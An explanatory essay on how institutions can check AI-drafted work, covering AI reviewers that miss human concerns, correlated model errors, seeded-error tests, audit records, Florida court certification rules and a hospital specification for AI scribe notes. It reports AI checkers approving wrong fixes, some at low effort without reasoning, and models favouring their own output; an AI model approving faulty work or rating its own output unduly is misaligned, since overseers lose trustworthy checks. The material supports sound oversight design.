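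Most office documents, like the instruction files that tell AI agents how to behave in a software project, have no tests. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files. Three AI reviewers given the same files raised only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of those concerns. In the projects' own reviews, completeness and factual correctness accounted for 24.6 per cent of human reviewers' concerns and 5.4 per cent of AI reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers commented more on structure and rarely caught out-of-date or unnecessary instructions.

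That score does not count valid concerns that no human raised, so it understates what AI reviewers can contribute. It does show that they are a poor substitute for the people who raised the original concerns. One likely reason is that the model lacks unwritten knowledge about the project. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32 per cent of developers reported that AI comments can be wrong for this reason.

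### Why a second checker may add little

Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of faulty letters will both miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent. If the second misses 60 per cent of the letters the first missed, 12 per cent get past both. If they miss exactly the same letters, 20 per cent get past both and the second check adds nothing. An office can't work out the combined miss rate from the two detection rates alone. It has to give both checkers the same faulty letters and count the ones that both miss.

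Shen and colleagues' results allow this calculation for one model at two settings. Opus accepted 26 of the 55 wrong fixes at medium effort and 25 at high effort. If the misses had been independent, it would have accepted about 12 of the wrong fixes at both settings. It accepted 24 at both, so running both would have caught only one more wrong fix than running high effort alone. The researchers also repeated 20 reviews at high effort, and none of the verdicts changed.

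Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This matters for checking because a model that compares a draft with its own answer will pass an error it would have made itself.

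These averages hide large differences. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1 and 46.5 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The choice of second model can therefore matter a great deal, and the developer's name is only a rough guide to whether it will repeat the first model's errors.

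A checker from a different model family is still a sensible place to start. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that such a checker was often more useful than one from the same family, and especially more useful than the author model checking itself. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking their own answers and better at checking those of other families. This result and Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models can both hold, because a stronger checker can catch more errors overall while the errors it misses are increasingly ones the author model also makes.

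*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that adding checkers doesn't remove a blind spot they all share. If no model in the chain can recognise the error in 10 of every 100 faulty letters, at least those 10 get through, whether the chain has two models or twenty.

Giving a checker a different source of evidence often helps more than using a different model. Suppose a clerk attaches last year's fee schedule and a model drafts a notice from it. A second model from another company, given the same attachment, will confirm every amount, but a simple program that compares the notice with the current schedule in the finance system will find any outdated amounts.

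Models may also favour their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested, and signs that models in the same family favoured each other. In *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by up to 90 per cent compared with other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38 per cent.

Part of this may not be bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from real differences in quality by comparing a model's scores with independent judgments. These studies mostly measure which answers a model rates highly, not whether it detects a wrong date. For an office, they are a reason to avoid using the author model as the checker, but they can't replace a test on its own errors.

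### Whether models can verify their own work

Some researchers expect models to become good enough at checking themselves that human checks will be unnecessary. They can cite methods in which a model answers several times and keeps the most common answer, or copies of a model criticise each other. Pereira and colleagues' results give this view some support. Each of four models found more of the known defects after criticising and revising its own review, with gains of 3 to 13 percentage points.

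Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that a model can't detect an error it makes consistently, because every copy will repeat it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Those models are old, and the share is probably lower for current ones. The Princeton result also suggests that opening the sources matters more than rethinking the answer, since the same model did far better with search.

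Liu and colleagues also claim that checking requires the same abilities as writing, which seems too strong. A program that cannot write a brief can confirm that a cited case exists, and a model that opens the cited page has evidence that the model that wrote the text may not have used.

Their more important argument is that even if a model could check its work perfectly, someone would still have to understand the content and accept responsibility for its use. Better benchmark scores can't refute this, because it isn't a claim about accuracy. The relevant evidence is how courts and regulators treat failures. Andrew Adams, a partner at a law firm, told TechNewsWorld that a lawyer's certification of a filing "cannot be outsourced to a machine", and said a federal court in Oregon had imposed $110,000 in sanctions over invented cases. Cat Casey, a legal technology expert, added that courts have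 not accepted a trusted software brand as a defence.

Accountability requires a human approver, but a person doesn't have to make every comparison. If software catches 95 per cent of wrong amounts and a tired clerk catches 70 per cent, using the clerk instead sends more wrong amounts to students without making anyone more accountable. The head of the fees office can answer for the notices in either case, if she knows what the software compared and can open the evidence. Where the law requires a person to check, as it does for the authorities cited in a Californian court filing, software can only supplement that person's check.

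### A clause for replacing a human check

A specification should say when software may take over a comparison that a person used to make. The clause below is invented and covers the amounts, dates and charges in fee notices. The software may replace the human comparison only while all four conditions hold:

1. In the latest test it caught at least 87 of 100 faulty notices, with errors of the kinds the office's current model makes, and flagged no more than 5 per cent of sound notices.
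2. It takes the current fee schedule directly from the finance system and doesn't use anything the author attached.
3. A named member of the fees office owns the check, repeats the test after any change to the software or the model that drafts the notices, and may switch the check off.
4. Any notice that the software flags or can't read goes to a person, who compares it with the schedule and records the decision. No other model may overrule a flag.

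The first condition is a form of qualification for the checker. If the human check catches 80 per cent of faulty notices, the software should do at least as well. Catching 87 or more out of 100 faulty notices is good evidence that the software's true detection rate is above 80 per cent, because software with a rate of exactly 80 per cent would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. An office whose model makes errors in 3 per cent of notices would need more than 3,000 notices to collect 100 real errors, so it will probably have to add some seeded errors.

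The limit on false alarms determines how much time the software saves. Suppose 30 of a month's 1,000 notices are faulty. Software that barely meets the first condition would flag about 26 of them and about 49 sound ones, leaving a person 75 notices to check. At a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, the highest in Shen and colleagues' test, it would flag 194 of the sound notices. Fewer than one in eight flagged notices would then be faulty, and staff would soon start dismissing the flags.

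The second condition reduces the risk that the author and the checker make the same mistake. The fourth matters because an extra checker is most useful when it disagrees, and a majority vote among models could overrule the one correct objection. If a person later finds an error that the software missed, the owner should add that error to the next test.

The office should also ask what the human checker used to notice outside the written comparison. A clerk comparing amounts might see that a notice is addressed to a student who has left. The software will miss this unless someone adds that comparison, and testing it with wrong amounts wouldn't reveal the gap.

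### What a green tick covers

Many tools reduce their results to a colour. RealityCheck labels each citation green for verified, yellow for caution or red for incorrect, with an explanation. A hurried partner who sees forty green labels may conclude that the brief is sound, but the tool has checked only the citations. Casey told TechNewsWorld that an invented legal theory "passes every cite check and still blows up your case". In the earlier hypothetical brief about freezing a bank account, the cited decision would get a green label because it is real and accurately quoted, even though it rested on facts missing from the new case.

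A display that shows only "pass" can also hide how little work went into an approval. At low effort, Opus approved 70 of Shen and colleagues' 90 fixes, 18 of them without any of the intermediate reasoning it normally produces before an answer. Six of those 18 fixes were wrong.

The specification can require the tool to show a separate result for each check, including checks nobody has done. For a citation, this might read "case found, quotation matched, support not checked, later decisions not checked". The brief as a whole needs separate lines for omissions and reasoning, which stay marked as unchecked until a person fills them in. If the software can only produce a tick, the office should at least relabel the tick, since people are less likely to misread "case found in database" than "verified". The office can test the new label by asking a few approvers to write down what they think it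 covers.

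## Recording the checks and testing whether they catch errors

A label such as "quotation matched, support not checked" briefly records a check. A fuller record lets someone who wasn't there see what the checker compared. It also provides some of the numbers an institution needs to find out whether its checks catch errors, though even well-kept records aren't enough to show that on their own.

### What to record

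The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects from November, describes a hypothetical failure. A language model drafts a code study, which sets out the building rules that apply to a design. The study cites a provision on how long the building's frame must withstand fire, but that provision doesn't exist in the edition of the code that applies to the project. The model has combined the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment. Nobody has the job of tracing the citation. The architect who seals the drawings reads the conclusion but not the provision, and the building gets its permit. Months later someone notices the error and asks who reviewed the study.

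The guide tells firms to record the AI's contribution, the test, the source, the verifier and the result as the work proceeds. Adding the output, the model version and any correction brings the total to eight items. The hypothetical record below shows what the firm might have had if someone had made the check.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Code study, page 4: fire-resistance rating of the frame |
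| AI contribution | Drafted the paragraph and supplied the citation |
| Model version | The vendor's exact identifier |
| Check made | Find the cited provision and compare it with the paragraph |
| Source used | The adopted edition of the building code, with local amendments |
| Checker | Name, date, start and finish time |
| Result | Failed: no such provision in this edition |
| Correction | Architect cited the provision in force and worked out the rating again |

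The most important entry in the record is the source the checker used. A checker who looked in the other jurisdiction's code might have found the amendment there and reported a pass in good faith. If the record names the edition, a colleague can quickly spot the mistake. Recording the model version lets the firm later find everything else that version drafted. The record should also include failed checks, because a firm that keeps only the corrected document can't work out how often its model errs.

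According to the guide, a missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the work, but it leaves the firm relying on memory. A plans examiner, an insurer or an opposing lawyer may ask for the record. The guide does not claim that keeping a record will protect a firm from liability.

### Controls as stated, operated and evidenced

An article on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' commentary, uses a distinction from auditing. The stated control is what the policy requires, such as human review of AI output. The operating control is what makes the review happen, including the reviewer's training, time, sources and power to reject the output. The evidence of operation is the record that the review happened in a particular case.

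An institution can have any one of these without the others. In the architects' example, no procedure assigned the check, so the firm lacked even a stated control for the citation. Sullivan & Cromwell had one, but its lawyers didn't follow it. Many offices probably have staff who check carefully but don't record their checks.

The article mentions reviewers who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. If there are 300 items and seven working hours, each item gets 84 seconds. If the row allows six minutes, the control can't be operating as written, whatever the records show. An office can make this comparison from its own records, without asking anyone, if they include start and finish times. The same entries show whether the check came before the release.

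Mondaq also warns that an approval record may not show what information the approver had or whether they evaluated the output independently. Courts have the same problem whenever they rely on a signature.

### What a signature proves

Florida tried three forms of signed assurance in five months. On 15 January 2026, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida issued *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, an order for the state courts in Miami-Dade County. It required anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose that use and certify that all facts, authorities and citations "have been independently reviewed and verified for accuracy". That wording does not identify the reviewer, so a partner could arguably sign based on an associate's word.

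On 19 May the court replaced this with the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*. Signers now had to certify that they had personally read and verified every citation and any language drafted by AI. They no longer had to disclose AI used only for routine research, citation checks or grammar.

The new certificate lasted less than four weeks. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, decided on 28 May, everyone who has signed a filing since 15 June has represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not anyone used AI. A companion order, *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), bars the state's other courts from imposing their own AI disclosures and certificates, which had varied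 from court to court. Federal courts set their own rules, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires every filing to certify whether AI was used.

The May certificate described what the signer had done, while the June rule describes the state of the document. A lawyer who read every case carefully but overlooked one wrong citation could have signed honestly in May. Under the June rule, that lawyer's representation would be false, although the court may choose not to impose sanctions. The June representation is narrower in that it covers legal authorities but not facts or analysis. None of the three versions mentions decisions that the filing should have cited but didn't.

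A signature shows that a named person accepted responsibility on a given date. The court can sanction that person, and the prospect of sanctions may make people more careful, but a signature is weak evidence that anybody opened the sources. Robinson and colleagues advise firms to collect periodic attestations from lawyers that they are using AI properly. These are even weaker evidence, because one signature covers months of work. Before signing a filing, a partner should see a record for each citation, with the checker's name and the source they opened.

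### What the record costs

Suppose the benefits office's checkers spend six minutes on each of 1,000 letters a month, and the office asks them to spend two more minutes recording each check. The recording would take 33 hours a month. If the office has only the original 100 hours, its checkers would get through 750 letters instead of 1,000. At the original error rate of 2 per cent, each check prevented £6.40 of loss, so the 250 missing checks would cost the office and its recipients £1,600 a month. These figures are invented, but any record that people fill in by hand takes time away from checking.

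Software can fill in most of the record, including the letter's number, the model version, the time and the edition of the source the checker opened. If the checker adds only the result and any correction, and this takes 15 seconds, recording time falls to about four hours a month. Light outputs such as meeting notes need no record.

If a form fills in "no errors found" by default, somebody who checks nothing still produces a perfect record. It is better to ask for something the checker can get only by making the comparison, such as the total from the fee schedule or the number of the paragraph that supports a claim.

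Records also carry risks, besides taking time to keep. They may contain personal data, and the other side in a lawsuit may ask to see them. An honest entry that someone skipped a check will then hurt the firm. But a firm that writes less, which some lawyers will consider safer, loses its evidence of the checks that were done well and can't find its own weak spots.

### What experiments show about human reviewers

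Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. Checks may prevent fines, or it may equally be that badly run teams both skip checks and break rules.

Experiments give better evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

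| | Mostly older AI, 2020–2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from 171 results) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

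One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows both patterns. People sorted photographs of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

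Results vary widely between the studies behind these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 loss comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The 2026 analysis audited only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and it warns that the agents may have missed studies or misread numbers.

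The experiments also differ from the checks that a specification describes. Most participants in the 2024 analysis gave a second opinion, choosing among a few answers after seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas a clerk with the current fee schedule open has evidence that the model may not have used. The results are therefore most worrying for outputs in the judgement category and for approvers who see only the draft. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support for having software do the lookups and a person do the reasoning. They tested many such factors separately and do not claim that the division of labour caused the improvement.

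A checker can introduce errors into sound work, which the break-even formula for checks did not include. Suppose 30 of 1,000 fee notices are faulty and a checker fixes 24 of them. If the checker also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the 970 sound notices, that creates 29 new errors, and 35 faulty notices go out instead of 30. The record would show 53 corrections, which would make the checker look excellent, so the checker should record the source that justifies each correction.

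### Over-reliance in professional work

The opposite failure is to accept a wrong answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on professionals. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that recruiters with a higher-quality AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

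Professionals can also ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Telling staff to trust AI less is therefore not enough, because it would have helped the radiologists but not these doctors.

All these experiments used older models. More recent evidence from practice concerns whether using AI erodes skill. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, and critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Margondai and colleagues treat the loss of skill as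 possible but unproven.

People are poor judges of how well they check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people. Each time, participants worked on four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Those who used ChatGPT also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

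The share of correct answers fell from 95.2 per cent on the simplest problem to 47.8 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that their answer was right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Participants were 13.8 points less sure that they could prove an answer than that it was correct. A checker's form could use that difference by replacing the question "is this right?" with "what would prove this?"

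The study is too small and informal to support much more. One person's answer moves a result by three to five points, the volunteers all came from one campus, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the third survey alone, reports a gap of up to 80.8 points between belief and accuracy, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The researchers also did not test how well participants could check AI solutions. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong AI solutions and see whether they notice.

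### When required oversight gives false assurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

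Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and trust the algorithm. His evidence comes mostly from systems that score people, such as those that advise judges on releasing defendants. A clerk who compares an amount with a schedule has an easier task, but the argument applies to any institution that justifies a weak model by promising that somebody will check its output.

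*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further. It argues that a reviewer can find an error in an AI's analysis only by already knowing or working out the right analysis, and that this removes the benefit of using AI. This is roughly right for reasoning but too strong for many outputs, since looking up a citation takes far less time than writing a brief. The planning office allowed four hours to check the reasons for each rezoning recommendation because the second planner has to redo the work.

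Laws rarely specify how well the overseer must perform. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists American bills that require "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that they can oversee anything.

Margondai and colleagues therefore want regulators to write their rules as measurable performance standards, such as detection rates, "not as staffing requirements". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for testing whether reviewers can detect errors and change outcomes, because a record that a review took place may be little evidence that they can do either.

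But a performance standard alone doesn't make anyone responsible for answering a complaint, appearing before a judge or stopping the work when the measured detection rate falls. Florida's rule applies to whoever signs. The EU's AI Act, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises it, requires human overseers who can interpret a system's output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the system.

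An institution can name who does a check and also set how many errors the check must catch. The fee-notice row, for example, could keep its named checker and approver and also require the check to catch at least 80 per cent of faulty notices in a regular test. Staff will reasonably fear that managers will use the test to rank them. The institution should therefore apply the standard to the check as a whole, including its time limits and sources, and examine the time limits and sources first when the rate is low.

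### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test a check is to put known errors into the work and count how many the checkers find. Many airport X-ray machines have done this for years by occasionally adding a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns straight afterwards that the weapon wasn't real, and the airport gets a running detection rate.

To test whether checkers catch errors, an office has to plant some itself. Someone who doesn't check notices takes correct drafts and adds mistakes that the current model is known to make, such as leaving out a charge for part-time students. Checkers should know that the office does this but not when. The specification's owner keeps a list of the altered notices, and the sending system must block each one until someone has restored the original. Otherwise, a student will eventually receive a false demand.

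If checkers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. If they catch 16 of 20, the measured rate is the same, but the range widens to about 58 to 92 per cent.

Seeding errors also makes reviewers search harder, because they expect to find something, so the catch rate during a test is probably higher than it would be without seeded errors. The extra effort is a benefit if the office seeds all the time, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software testing, recommends seeded faults partly to keep reviewers in practice. An office that seeds for only one month a year gets little of that benefit, and its measured rate probably overstates the rate for the rest of the year.

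The same source suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often the machine is wrong, which takes almost no effort. Suppose 3 per cent of notices are faulty. A checker who catches 80 per cent of those has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong in 200 notices, so someone who finds no faults in 200 has probably stopped looking. Fifty notices are too few to tell, since an equally good checker would find nothing wrong in them about 30 per cent of the time.

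### Blind rechecks

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others, a second person rechecks a random sample of outputs that have already passed, without seeing the first checker's result. The lawyer in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol worked this way. The rechecker should have more time than the original checker and no responsibility for the work. The American Institute of Architects (AIA, 2025) calls this a second-party audit if the rechecker is from inside the firm and a third-party audit if they are independent of it.

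Suppose the benefits office's checkers find 16 faulty letters in a month and pass the other 984. A careful recheck of 200 of those finds one more faulty letter. That suggests about five among all 984, so the checkers caught about 16 of 21, or 76 per cent. But this estimate is based on a single missed letter, so the number missed could plausibly be anything from 1 to 27, and the detection rate anything from 37 to 94 per cent.

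Rechecks are therefore an inefficient way to measure a rate when errors are rare. They are useful because they find errors that the office can add to its seeded tests. The sample should also include letters that the first checker corrected, because nothing else will reveal a wrong correction.

### Two independent checkers

Two people can check the same long document separately and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

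Suppose checker A finds 24 errors, checker B finds 20, and 16 of these are the same. B found 16 of A's 24, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all errors, B's 20 must be two-thirds of the total, which is therefore 30. In general:

estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ errors that both found

The estimated total here is 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30 errors. A and B together found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so about 2 remain. A found 16 of B's 20 errors, a detection rate of 80 per cent, and B found 16 of A's 24, or 67 per cent.

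The method assumes that A's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether B found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose both checkers work from last year's fee schedule and therefore both miss another 10 errors. A still finds 24 errors and B finds 20, with 16 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 30. But the true total is 40, so 12 errors remain undetected instead of 2, and A's real detection rate is 60 per cent.

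The estimate can be too low even when the checkers have no complete blind spot. For example, a document might have 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each checker might find 90 per cent of the easy errors and 30 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each finds 24 errors, and they have 18 in common, nearly all of them easy. Together they find 30. The formula estimates 32 errors in total, which would leave 2 undetected, but 10 remain.

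The office should treat the result as a minimum, especially if both checkers trained together or used the same AI tool. It can partly test whether they miss the same errors by planting some hard ones beforehand and counting those that neither person finds. The method works only if both checkers make the same comparisons. If one looks at amounts and the other at dates, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. The checkers also have to agree which of their findings are errors before the office calculates the estimate.

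### When to change a row

Test results are of little use unless the row specifies in advance what happens if they are bad. The triggers below are invented examples for the fee-notice row.

| Signal | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Checkers catch fewer than 35 of 50 seeded errors | Reviews the time limit, the sources and the training; a second person checks every notice until a new test passes |
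| A checker corrects nothing in 200 notices in a row | Runs a seeded test that week |
| A notice demands money that a student did not owe | Holds similar notices until it finds the cause |
| New model version, new fee schedule or new kind of notice | Retests the model and writes new seeded errors |
| Staff use the exception more than twice in a term | Revises the deadline or the hours |
| Checkers catch at least 45 of 50 in two tests, and the model's error rate is below break-even | May check a sample instead of every notice |

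The standard is 80 per cent, or 40 of 50 errors, but the first threshold is 35 to allow for chance. Checkers who really catch 80 per cent of errors will find fewer than 40 in about four tests out of ten, so a threshold of 40 would often raise false alarms. They will find fewer than 35 only about 3 per cent of the time. If their true rate has dropped to 60 per cent, they will find fewer than 35 in about nine tests out of ten.

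A trigger works only if somebody notices the event. Mondaq asks how an organisation would learn that a model, its data or its use had changed enough to need another review. Checkers may well not know that a vendor has updated the model, so the owner should compare the version in each month's records with the version in the register.

### After an error escapes

Suppose a student complains that a fee notice includes a laboratory charge for a course without a laboratory. The office corrects the notice, tells the student, and then uses its records to find other notices that might have the same error. If the records show that the same model version and the same edition of the fee schedule produced 212 notices for students in that department, someone can recheck those 212 before the payment deadline. Without records, the office would have to recheck the whole term's notices or hope that the error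 was unique.

The office should tell people what went wrong. Robinson and colleagues recount that in *Lacey*, the email sent with the revised brief suggested only an accidental production error. The court concluded that the lawyers had a chance to fix the problem and didn't.

The office can use the auditors' distinction to find the cause. If no row required anyone to compare laboratory charges with the course list, the specification was inadequate. If a row required the comparison but the checker had no access to the list, the check could not operate. If the checker had the list but the record shows no comparison, the checker skipped the step, and the office needs to know whether there was time to do it.

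Sometimes everyone does the work properly and the checker still misses an error. The fees office expects about 6 of every 1,000 notices to go out faulty, so one complaint is no evidence that anything has changed. If an office adds a step to the check after every complaint, eventually nobody will have time to finish it. The office should instead add the error to the next seeded test, compare the number of escapes with the number it expected, and change the row if there are clearly more or if one did serious harm.

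Nobody should edit the original record, even to make it more accurate. The office adds a dated note instead, because the original record is its only evidence of what the checker knew at the time.

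## A complete specification for a hospital

A hospital needs several rows in its specification, because its staff use AI for work as different as a child's medicine doses and the minutes of a meeting about parking. The hospital in this section, its rules and any numbers without a source are invented. It is set in England, which already has official guidance on AI-drafted notes.

### What studies found in AI-drafted records

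An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used one for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of the rated drafts omitted something the doctor would have included, 11.5 per cent contained something made up, and 9.3 per cent misused something that was said, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Some drafts had more than one fault. Most faults were mild, but 5.3 per cent of drafts had one that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. The doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for, so other hospitals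 may see different rates.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies. It reports that 1.47 per cent of the sentences in notes were made up and 3.45 per cent of the sentences in transcripts were omitted. Of the made-up sentences, 44 per cent could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 per cent of the omissions. In a direct comparison, clinicians writing their own notes left out more than the AI did, so omissions are a reason to check the AI's drafts but not necessarily a reason for clinicians to go back to typing notes themselves.

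Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit. At Davis, doctors changed 9 per cent of the words in the median draft, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Doctors signed 14.9 per cent of drafts without any edit. That isn't alarming by itself, since they found no fault in 68 per cent of the drafts they rated. But if that rate held, ten drafts in a row would all be faultless only about 2 per cent of the time, so ten unedited notes in a row would be a reason to ask the doctor about them.

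Most edits concern clinical content rather than style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes at another Californian hospital. Tests and procedures appeared in 40 per cent of the edits, symptoms in 30.3 per cent and medicines in 27.3 per cent. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

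A discharge summary tells the patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 summaries by doctors at a Dutch hospital with AI versions for the same patients. Eight clinicians scored the summaries, two to each pair, without knowing which were written by AI. The AI versions were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both raters trusted 85.3 per cent of the AI versions and 95.5 per cent of the doctors'. Twenty AI versions scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nearly half of those lacked the plan for further care.

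The raters noticed nothing made up, but they could not see the full patient record. They could therefore tell that a summary had no plan, but not that it left out an abnormal blood test or contained a plausible falsehood. A smaller German study, *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 AI-written summaries. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of them. These tools date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, so the hospital has to measure how often its own tool makes mistakes.

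### What official guidance asks for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. A hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and audit its notes. It should also collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the supplier's, and plan to retrain staff when the product changes.

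NHS England wrote the part on regulation with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals. A scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably counts as a medical device. CQC inspectors may look for evidence of staff training and a process for reporting incidents. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that a hospital doesn't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in their care, but must be open about it.

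The guidance covers the review itself in much less detail, so the specification has to state what the clinician compares with what, which errors may remain and how many minutes the review should take. It also needs a separate test for each output. This is consistent with *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, a policy from the American medical school WMed, under which approval of a tool for one context doesn't carry over to another.

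### The table

Every record includes the model version, the checker's name, the start and finish times, and any errors found. The record column lists what else to keep. Minutes need only the label shown.

| Output | Check | Standard | Checker | Approver | Model tier | Record | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes drafted from recorded speech | List the problems, findings and decisions from memory, then find each in the draft; read every sentence; compare medicines with the prescribing system. Allow 4.5 minutes | Nothing missing, made up or wrong that could change care; slips of style may pass | The clinician who was present | The same clinician | Version with a serious fault in at most 12 of 400 test notes | The list made from memory | In an emergency transfer, the clinician may send the draft marked "unchecked", telephones the receiving doctor and checks it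 before the shift ends |
| Discharge summaries | Go down the results, procedures, prescriptions and referrals in the patient record and find each one that matters; then trace each statement back | Diagnosis, course of treatment, results, changed medicines and follow-up all present and right | A doctor who treated the patient on the ward | The consultant in charge | Version with a serious fault in at most 12 of 400 test summaries | The time at which the checker opened the patient record | If a patient leaves at night, the ward doctor sends a checked medicine list and the summary follows within 24 hours |
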